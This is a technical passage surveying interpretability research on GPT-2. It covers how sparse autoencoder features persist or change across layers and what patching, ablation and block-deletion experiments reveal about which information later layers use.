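In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained 12 of these dictionaries, each with 24,576 features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists the "layer 0" dictionary as describing the input to block 0, which is the embedding state. Bloom's "layer 4" dictionary therefore describes the state after block 3.

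| State | Variance explained | Active features per token | GPT-2's loss using the rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding state | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| After block 0 | 98.4% | 15 | 3.33 |
| After block 3 | 95.8% | 33 | 3.44 |
| After block 6 | 93.1% | 57 | 3.45 |
| After block 8 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| After block 10 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

GPT-2's normal loss on this text is about 3.3, so the rebuilt states preserve most of what the model needs. (Bloom later found a bug in an extra loss term for reviving unused features, but judged the dictionaries still quite good.)

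When a state doubles in length, the squared error quadruples but the activity penalty only doubles. Bloom used the same $\lambda$ at every depth, so the penalty had less relative weight in training where the states are longer. The rise from 12 to 71 active features therefore doesn't show that later states hold six times as much content.

### What early features respond to

Features in the embedding state can depend only on the token and its position. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Bloom's dictionaries for single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. One fires on "follow", "follows" and "followed", and another on "Manhattan". They found 364 across all 12 dictionaries. Of these, 331 were in the embedding state, 17 in the state after block 0, and at most four at any later depth.

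The total depends heavily on the definition. Cho and colleagues counted only complete words that follow a space, and without that rule the total is 4,227. Despite the steep fall, a linear probe can still identify the word's base form about half the time at the end of GPT-2 small, so later states still hold information about the word.

In Bloom's examples, one feature after block 1 fires on "President" and raises the scores of presidents' first names, while another fires on "c" when the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word. After block 4, a feature responds to short passages of thanks or apology, and after block 9, one responds to violence and conflict. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes features two thirds of the way through GPT-2 small that respond to local context and promote small sets of tokens. These are all selected examples,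 so they don't show how common each kind of feature is.

### Matching features by direction

One way to link two dictionaries is to compare their directions. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the features of layers $A$ and $B$ by choosing the permutation $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \right\rVert^2$$

Matching features this way requires only the dictionaries' weights, not text. But a permutation pairs each feature with exactly one other, so a feature that vanishes or splits still gets a match, though a poor one.

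*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) instead multiplies each earlier feature's direction by the later dictionary's encoder weights. Ignoring the encoder's constant terms, the result is how strongly each later feature would respond if the earlier feature's vector arrived unchanged, so it is a natural test for pass-through.

In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found a sharp break at block 0. Of the features in the embedding state, 86.8% had no match after block 0, meaning no feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The share without a match was only 16% at block 1 and 30–40% at later blocks.

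They also measured how well the 50 main directions of each dictionary aligned with those of the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alignment was 0.26 across block 0 and above 0.9 across later blocks. Two random sets of 50 directions in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.2, so the main directions before and after block 0 align little better than chance. This fits with block 0 rewriting each token as an effective embedding. Single-token features kept their directions better than other features did, so some of the original token vectors probably pass through.

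### Matching features by joint activation

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by the tokens they fire on rather than by their direction. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next dictionary. They counted a feature as passed through if at least one of these correlations was 0.95 or higher. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each step, and the share rises to 80% in later layers.

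Cho and colleagues' figures suggest much more continuity in later layers, but their threshold is far looser. They use a cosine of 0.3, which allows two directions to be 73 degrees apart.

The two methods also measure different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire in proportion to each other. We should expect the second case if a block re-encodes a word and drops the original vector.

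One long chain of matches follows a feature for "panic". GPT-3.5 described each feature based on the tokens that activated it most.

| State | Correlation with the match after the next block | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding state | 0.97 | terms related to panic and anxiety |
| After block 0 | 0.99 | intense fear or alarm |
| After block 1 | 0.99 | the word "panic" |
| After block 2 | 0.99 | fear or distress |
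| After block 3 | 0.98 | urgency or crisis |
| After block 4 | 0.96 | the concept of panic |

The descriptions change across layers, but the correlations suggest that this comes mostly from how GPT-3.5 described the feature, not from the feature itself. A feature can't change from detecting a word to detecting any sense of crisis while still firing on nearly the same tokens. The table's last row has a match above the threshold, so the chain reaches at least the state after block 5, and the table doesn't show the feature disappearing.

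Even if each feature in a chain closely matches the next, the first and last may be much less similar. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations (after subtracting their means), and the six angles here add up to 66 degrees. The correlation between the first and last features could therefore be as low as 0.40, though it would be about 0.89 if the small changes at each step are unrelated.

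Balcells and colleagues think such features probably pass through the residual stream unchanged. But block 0 could equally be re-encoding the "panic" feature, since most directions change there and joint activation would look the same in either case.

Other features change along the way. After block 1, one feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature after block 3 responds to evidence in court. Block 0 also seems to merge some tokens. When either of two features in the embedding state fires, a feature for "Life" almost always fires after block 0. The two features probably respond to "Life" with and without a preceding space, which are separate tokens in GPT-2. GPT-3.5 described one as organisations with "Life" in their name and the other as terms related to MetLife Stadium and Half-Life, but the embedding state contains no context, so neither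 feature can detect an organisation or a stadium.

Joint activation doesn't prove that one feature causes the next. When Balcells and colleagues switched off features one at a time, features more correlated with the one switched off changed more on average, but the relationship was weak.

### One dictionary for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the states after every block, so they didn't need to match features between layers. They kept only the 32 largest activations for each state, a method called TopK, instead of penalising activity. They also divided the reconstruction error by the variance of the states so that late states, which have larger norms, wouldn't dominate training.

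On GPT-2 small, the dictionary left 9.3% of the variance unexplained, and using its rebuilt states raised the model's loss by 0.76. Bloom's separate dictionaries raised the loss by at most about 0.27, although they used different text and often more active features.

They expected a feature to switch on at a token and stay on through later layers. To test this, they measured how a feature $j$'s activity at token $t$ is distributed over layers:

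$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

For each feature, the paper reports the variance of the layers where it is active at a single token, which was roughly 1–10% of the variance for the same feature over all tokens. It doesn't report how often a feature stays active for several layers at the same token. Most of the experiments used Pythia models, but the paper describes GPT-2 small's patterns as similar.

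We can convert these percentages into numbers of layers. Activity spread evenly across $n$ neighbouring layers has a variance of $(n^2 - 1)/12$, which is 0 for one layer, 0.25 for two, 1.25 for four and 11.9 for twelve. If a feature's activity over all tokens is spread evenly across the 12 layers, a ratio of 2% corresponds to activity in about two layers at a single token, and 10% to about four. So features seem to stay active for only a few layers at any one token, though different tokens can activate the same feature at very different depths.

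This can be consistent with the long chain for "panic", because Lawson and colleagues' single dictionary has only one direction per feature across all layers. If a block re-encodes "panic" in a new direction, Balcells and colleagues can still match the old and new features, while Lawson and colleagues' dictionary needs a different feature for it. In Pythia, Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changing directions by applying the tuned lens to the states first. Features then stayed active for somewhat more layers at each token, but the overall pattern was similar.

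Dilution may be another cause, because a vector that passes through unchanged becomes smaller relative to the state. Lawson and colleagues standardised the states before encoding them, so the matching feature's activation would also shrink and could fall out of the top 32. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that many activations in TopK dictionaries lie close to the cut-off at three depths in GPT-2. These dictionaries also detected rare features less reliably than common ones.

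### Crosscoders and transcoders

A crosscoder can follow a feature through a change of direction. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it reads the states from several layers together and reconstructs them all from one shared set of activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_\ell$$

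Each feature has one activation but a separate direction at every layer. In the two-token toy model from the first section, a crosscoder could represent token A with one feature whose direction changes from (3, 0) to (3, 4) to (0, 4). Comparing the directions would show where the re-encoding happens.

Because a feature's activation is shared across layers, we can't see the feature switch off at a later layer for one token but not another. Training can affect how many layers a feature covers. *fmxcoders* (2026) hides random layers during training, which pushes features to spread over more layers.

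Transcoders model what an MLP computes rather than what a state contains. They read the MLP's input and predict its output from a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes it, lets a feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) writes the predicted output at layer $\ell$ as

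$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\, a^{(s)}$$

where $a^{(s)}$ contains the activations of features that read the stream at layer $s$. A vector that the skip connection carries forward needs no transcoder feature, because no MLP has to write it. Transcoders are therefore better suited to studying transformation than pass-through. But if several blocks rewrite a feature in turn, a cross-layer transcoder may represent the whole chain as one step.

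### When only the dictionary has changed

A feature can seem to vanish between two layers because the two dictionaries divide the same content differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both dictionaries, so the other 70% seemed to disappear. Balcells and colleagues' finding that more than half of features disappear in GPT-2 therefore means little without a similar baseline.

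Splitting alone can produce such a result. Suppose the next dictionary divides a feature into several parts that fire on different tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the original's activations and those of a part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the feature's average squared activation and $m_i$ is the contribution from the tokens where part $i$ fires. For two equal parts, this is 0.71. For rarely active features, it is nearly the same as the correlation that Balcells and colleagues used, so a part has to keep at least 90% of the original to pass their 0.95 threshold. If the next dictionary gives slightly more than a tenth of a feature to another one, the feature counts as gone.

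The "evidence" example has the same problem. The court feature shows that the legal context is readable after block 3, but it may have been readable after block 1 too, even if the dictionary for that layer gave "evidence" only one feature.

Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that had disappeared remained in the part of the next state that its dictionary fails to reconstruct. They projected this error onto each old feature's direction and found no sign of the missing features. That makes it less likely that the next dictionary omitted them, but an old feature could still have split into several new ones. If the new features together reconstruct the old vector, none of it is left in the error. The test would also miss a feature that a block had re-encoded in a new direction.

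Bloom's dictionaries may be more trustworthy than the 30% figure suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with ReLU and an activity penalty, like Bloom's, were more stable than TopK ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs on GPT-2 small gave similar results with two random seeds at three depths, though this doesn't guarantee that each individual feature returns.

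Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features often reflect a small set of dimensions that appear in every run but are divided into features differently each time. This is reassuring about the dictionaries as a whole, but less so about using them to track input tokens, because unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and a detector for an uncommon word may therefore be unstable.

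The objection also applies much more to evidence that features disappear than to evidence that they persist. Differences between dictionaries can easily break a match, but they are unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.99 between features that detect different things. The "panic" chain is therefore good evidence that information about the word stays available, while the 80% in later layers could be largely an artefact.

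Two further measurements would help to separate these cases. One is to train a second dictionary on each state, with different starting weights, and count how many features have a match between the two. If 60% do, and 45% have a match after the next block, the block accounts for a drop of only 15 points. The other is to train a linear probe on the next state to predict the old feature's activation. The probe doesn't use the later dictionary, so it would work even if that dictionary had split the feature into many parts.

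## Changing activations to find what later layers use

The "panic" features suggest that information about a word stays available for many blocks, but researchers only observe GPT-2 when they use a feature dictionary or a probe. To find out whether later blocks use the information, they change it while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component such as an attention head or an MLP. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which can remove too much. Suppose a head adds either 9 or 11 to some coordinate, depending on which name it has read. Later weights may rely on the average of 10 as a constant. If zeroing the output harms the prediction, we can't tell whether later blocks used the name or only the constant.

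Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. In the example, this keeps the 10 and removes only the difference between names. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation to study GPT-2 small because zero ablation gave noisy results.

The reference sentences determine what the average removes. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same structure but three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The average keeps the information that there is a name at a given position, but removes which name it is and whether it has appeared before. An average over sentences like the original would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because they all repeat one.

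Activation patching uses a second sentence instead of an average:

1. Run GPT-2 on the original sentence and record the output.
2. Run it on a second sentence that differs only in the property of interest, and store its activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one activation with the stored one.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual and measure how much the output changes.

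For the Mary and John sentences, the output measure is the logit difference, $\mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$. It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

If we patch the whole state at one position and the output changes, some later component uses information from that position. But the patch replaces the original embedding, its re-encoded form and everything attention has added, so it doesn't show which of these mattered. Patching only the embedding state doesn't separate them either, because every block then recomputes its output from the new embedding.

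### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component receives from another while holding other routes fixed. Suppose an early component writes a number $u$ into the stream, a middle block reads it and adds $3u$, and a late head reads the total, $4u$. Here $u$ is 1 for the original sentence and 0 for the second.

| Experiment | From the early component | From the middle block | Late head receives |
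|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path patching, direct route only | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Activation patching shows that the early output has a total effect of 4 on the late head. Path patching separates this into a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3 through the middle block. In GPT-2, direct and indirect effects rarely sum exactly to the total, because attention and layer normalisation are nonlinear.

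Wang and colleagues introduced this method to trace how attention heads influence one another. To test the route from an early head to a late one, they:

1. Ran GPT-2 on both sentences and stored all the activations.
2. Ran the original sentence again with the early head's output taken from the second sentence and every other head's output fixed at its original value.
3. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute, and recorded what the late head would now receive.
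4. Ran the original sentence once more, changing only the late head's input to the recorded one.
5. Measured the change in the logit difference.

The receiving end of a path can also be just a head's query, key or value input. The query at the position a head writes to and the keys at the positions it can read determine where it attends. The head then copies information from the values at the positions it attends to. Path patching can therefore distinguish information that affects where a head attends from information that the head copies.

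Because the MLPs recompute in step 3, a "direct" route here means one that avoids other attention heads. An MLP may still have re-encoded the information. To isolate what the residual stream carries without re-encoding, we would have to freeze the MLPs too.

### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, a set of components that together do most of the task. The researchers label heads by block and number, so head 9.6 is head 6 in block 9. The circuit predicts "Mary" roughly like this:

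- Heads in blocks 0 and 3 attend from the second "John" to the first and detect the repetition. A second group does the same in two steps: heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that the previous word was "John", and heads in blocks 5 and 6 find that record from the second "John".
- Four heads in blocks 7 and 8 pass this information from the second "John" to "to", the last word. There it makes later heads attend less to "John".
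- Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, attend from "to" mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Their average attention to the correct name is 0.59.

The name movers therefore need information about both names, but they get it in different ways. They read "Mary" from that word's own position. The copying test from the first section showed that a name's state just after the first MLP is enough for this.

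Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries but not on their values, because the copying test already suggested that these heads copy the input token. They therefore didn't measure what blocks 1 to 8 add to the name in an ordinary run.

The information about "John" depends much more on intermediate blocks. The four heads in blocks 7 and 8 could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the position where it first appeared. To compare the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the name, the position or both pointed elsewhere. They recorded these average logit differences:

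| What the heads indicate about the name | Correct position | Position of "Mary" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" instead of "John" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A wrong position is enough by itself to make the model prefer "John", but a wrong name is not. Adding extra text at the start of the sentence didn't change the result, so the signal seems to encode how far back the first "John" is rather than its absolute position.

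The distance between the two occurrences of "John" isn't in either one's embedding. Each embedding contains its own position but not the other's, so an attention head has to connect them. Where the late heads attend therefore depends on information that the model has clearly transformed, even if the name they copy from "Mary" has changed little since block 0.

GPT-2 small can do without any one of the 11 MLPs after the first, but disabling all 11 together reduces the logit difference to −1.1, which is about as damaging as disabling the first MLP alone. Disabling only one MLP at a time would not have revealed this dependence.

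Success rates on this task depend on how researchers score it. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. The second figure probably counts only the cases where the correct name is the top prediction among all tokens. The correct name's average probability is 49%, so another word could sometimes rank first.

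### The acronym circuit

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a similar division of work when GPT-2 small completes acronyms. They used 800 made-up names, such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be "L". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Lender" into "L" and "ender". They patched attention heads with activations from a sentence with a different third word, and found four heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) that mattered for all three letters. These heads, called letter movers, attend from the latest letter of the acronym to the capital letter of the next word and copy it.

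The model also needs information about which letter comes next. This can come from the "K" it has just written or from "Knee" in the original name. Patching the written letter worsened the model's predictions more than patching the earlier words. When both routes supply the same information, changing one shows only how much the predictions worsen while the other is still available.

The four letter movers and four supporting heads seem sufficient for the task. GPT-2 small did as well as before, or slightly better, when every other head's output was replaced with its average.

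The two circuits share some heads. Head 9.9 copies names in one and letters in the other, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 pass on information about the previous token in both. This suggests that late heads like 9.9 are general copying heads, and that earlier blocks supply the information about where to attend.

The circuits may differ in how they use MLPs. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that patching MLPs had no relevant effect on the acronym task. They attribute this to the task mostly requiring information to move between positions, which only attention can do. But an MLP could still re-encode the letter before attention moves it. If the letter movers relied on a form written by the first MLP, patching that MLP should have given them the wrong letter, so capital letters may reach late heads by another route, which may include pass-through.

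This is consistent with the result for names, because the two experiments disrupted different information. Disabling the first MLP in the Mary and John task could also affect the heads that detect the repeated name, while the acronym patch changed only the word whose letter the model was about to predict.

### Sentiment

In copying tasks, the correct output is a single known token. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) applied activation patching to a less clearly defined property, whether a sentence is positive or negative. Hatua trained a linear probe on GPT-2 small's last layer to classify sentiment, which it did with 95% accuracy on new examples. Hatua then patched activations between paired sentences at each of the 12 blocks and measured how the probe's output changed.

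The first set of tests swapped positive words for negative ones:

- Patching had the largest effect in blocks 0 to 3, with a peak at block 0.
- Across 2,000 pairs, patching at the sentiment word had a larger effect than patching elsewhere, with an average specificity score of 0.147.
- In blocks 0 to 3, the effect of a word varied little between contexts. The average variability was 0.038, compared with 0.356 in blocks 4 to 11.

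Hatua concludes that the early blocks detect a word's polarity largely independently of context. Patching the original word can have a smaller effect at later blocks even if the information is still needed, because attention may already have copied it to another position, as in the acronym task.

A second experiment tested 8,000 pairs that differed in features such as negation, sarcasm or the kind of film discussed. Blocks 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, blocks 4 to 7 for 39% and blocks 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected the middle blocks to matter most. He concludes that GPT-2 integrates most context in its late blocks. An even spread would give each group 33%, and the late blocks lead the middle ones by only 7 percentage points.

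The way he measured the effect may also explain this lead. The probe reads the last layer, so replacing the whole state there gives it the second sentence's state and will nearly always change its answer, whether or not the last block has done anything with context. Patches at earlier blocks leave more of the model to run on the original sentence, so they can have weaker effects.

Some of the supposedly contextual pairs only swap a word, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and their effect peaks at block 11. In the first experiment, the effect of the same kind of swap peaked at block 0, so the difference seems to come from the experimental set-up rather than from context.

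The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes 14 kinds of context in one place and 15 in another. It says 13 of them share blocks 9, 10 and 11 as their three most important, yet lists seven that peak in blocks 0 to 2. So the evidence is reasonable for early word-level polarity but weak for late integration of context. Measuring the effect on GPT-2's own next-word predictions would be a better test than using a probe.

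### Deleting and swapping whole blocks

We can also remove an entire block. The skip connection then carries everything written earlier straight to the next block. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this for every block in all four sizes of GPT-2, using a million tokens of text. They also swapped neighbouring blocks, for example by running block 6 before block 5.

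Deleting or swapping the first block severely damaged the model's predictions, which became very uncertain rather than settling on one wrong token. The middle blocks were much less sensitive. Across the models tested, which also included Pythia, predictions kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after most interventions. Swapping two neighbouring middle blocks did less damage than deleting one.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, gives figures for GPT-2 medium. He copied one block's weights into another block's place and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, keeping the worse of the two directions for each pair:

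| Neighbouring pair in GPT-2 medium | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Blocks 0 and 1 | 2.60 |
| The other 22 pairs | under 0.10 |
| Blocks 4 and 5, the closest pair | 0.036 |

Some of these figures need checking. Garcia also writes that every pair involving the last block exceeds 2.0, which can't be true if the figure for blocks 22 and 23 is below 0.10. For blocks 4 and 5, he reports an average over both directions of about 0.001, but it must be at least 0.018 because the worse direction is 0.036. His deletion results are easier to interpret: GPT-2 medium's perplexity rose by 5.1% without block 5, 6.5% without block 13, and 5.4% without block 15.

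Later blocks can therefore perform most of their computation without any particular middle block. Lad and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, a block's attention and MLP outputs stayed similar when they swapped the block with its neighbour. Those outputs should have changed more if the block depended heavily on what the previous one had just written.

The first block, block 0, is different, and Lad and colleagues suggest treating it as an extension of the embedding. Two interventions on GPT-2 small support this. Deleting block 0 ruins the predictions, even though the original token embedding remains in the stream. When McDougall and colleagues kept block 0's output and subtracted the token embedding, the average loss hardly changed. Later blocks evidently depend much more on what block 0 writes than on the original token embedding.

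The comparison is imperfect because deleting block 0 also removes the first information each position gets from earlier tokens, and it gives every later block an input unlike any it received in training.

### Pruning and retraining

A block can also be essential in the released model but replaceable after retraining. In *Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging*, Fabian (2026) removed blocks from GPT-2 medium based on a measure he calls utilisation. To calculate it, he averages each state's coordinates into one number, then compares its change between neighbouring tokens with its change between neighbouring layers. A block with little change between tokens has low utilisation.

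Utilisation was 12% for block 0, highest in the middle at 55% for block 12, and below 2% in the last two blocks. Fabian removed all blocks with utilisation below a chosen threshold, then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. The average loss was 19.1% worse than the original model's with blocks 7 to 18 left, and 18.7% worse with only blocks 11 to 13 left.

Both of these models lack block 0, yet they work reasonably well. The remaining blocks must have learned during training to use the embeddings directly, so we can't infer from this result what later blocks use in the original GPT-2.

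It also doesn't show that utilisation identifies the right blocks to remove. The loss is nearly the same with 12 blocks as with three, which suggests that the loss depends mainly on the retraining. A comparison with randomly chosen blocks would show whether the measure helps. It may not, because it tracks the average of a state's coordinates, which layer normalisation removes before any sublayer receives the state.

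### Limiting how far back a layer can read

If later layers used only recent outputs, the embedding and the first blocks' outputs would affect them only through intermediate layers. One experiment tested this in GPT-2 XL by restricting each sublayer's input to the outputs of the most recent $k$ layers.

With the smallest values of $k$, the loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the normal model. It fell smoothly as $k$ increased, most steeply between $k = 10$ and $k = 25$. Layers therefore seem to need what other layers wrote well over ten layers earlier, even though the state has since grown relative to those outputs. GPT-2 small, with only 12 blocks, seemed too shallow to show a clear cut-off.

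However, increasing $k$ also reduces the number of layers that the limit affects, which accounts for part of the improvement. With $k = 25$, the first 25 layers still read everything written before them, and only the other 23 lose information. A fairer comparison would test values of $k$ up to 20 and apply the limit only from layer 20 onwards, so that the same layers lose information each time.

The limit also removes the embedding, block 0's output and any constants that early layers supply at the same time. A version that always kept block 0's output would show whether later layers mainly need the current token's identity from the removed outputs. Replacing the hidden outputs with their averages would keep the constants. Without these checks, the experiment shows that distant outputs matter, but not which ones or why.

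### Unnatural activations

All these interventions can put GPT-2 into states that ordinary text never produces, so any damage may come from the unusual state rather than from the missing information. This concern applies especially to zero ablation, which includes deleting a block or hiding early outputs.

Mean ablation and patching reduce the problem by using averages or real activations, but they don't remove it. An activation that is normal in one sentence can be abnormal in combination with the activations from another. For instance, when Wang and colleagues paired the correct name with the wrong position, they gave the name movers two contradictory signals.

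But an unnatural state doesn't easily explain an effect that is both specific and predictable. In that experiment, the logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for correct information and −1 for misleading information, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. General disruption would make GPT-2 less certain about both names. With both signals reversed, it instead preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The first block's deletion is harder to interpret because it does make the predictions generally uncertain.

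Testing the proposed mechanism on new sentences also helps. If GPT-2 avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This experiment changed only the text, so it created no artificial activations.

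### Compensation by other components

An ablation may have little effect because other components take over. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other late heads copied the name instead, including some that had contributed little before. Of two heads that normally lower the correct name's score, one lowered it less and the other, 10.7, raised it.

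That 5% understates how much GPT-2 normally relies on the name movers. Path patching revealed their large direct effect because it held the other heads at their original values, which kept the backups from compensating. A small effect after ablation therefore shows only that GPT-2 can work without a component, which it may still normally use.

Disabling components in groups can reveal some of this redundancy. In GPT-2 medium, removing blocks 5, 13 and 15 together raised perplexity by 22.3%, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to only 17%. The remaining blocks may compensate for one missing block but be less able to compensate for three. Garcia offers another explanation, that each removal disturbs the input to later blocks.

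Finding every backup is difficult. The 26-head circuit alone keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the Mary and John task. But Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst group they found left a gap of 3.09 between the two logit differences, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

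Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing parts because dropout randomly disabled some during training. Lad and colleagues agree that dropout may have increased redundancy, but also point to the skip connections, which let later blocks read earlier outputs by many routes. Belrose and colleagues support the second explanation by citing earlier work on image-recognition networks with skip connections, which tolerated the loss of a layer even when no layers had been randomly removed during training.

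Compensation also limits what we can conclude from subtracting the token embedding after block 0, because some late heads may normally read the embedding while others compensate when it is removed. Path patching could test whether a particular late head reads the embedding by changing the embedding only in that head's input and freezing every block in between, including the MLPs. Repeating the test with block 0's output would show which of the two the head uses more.
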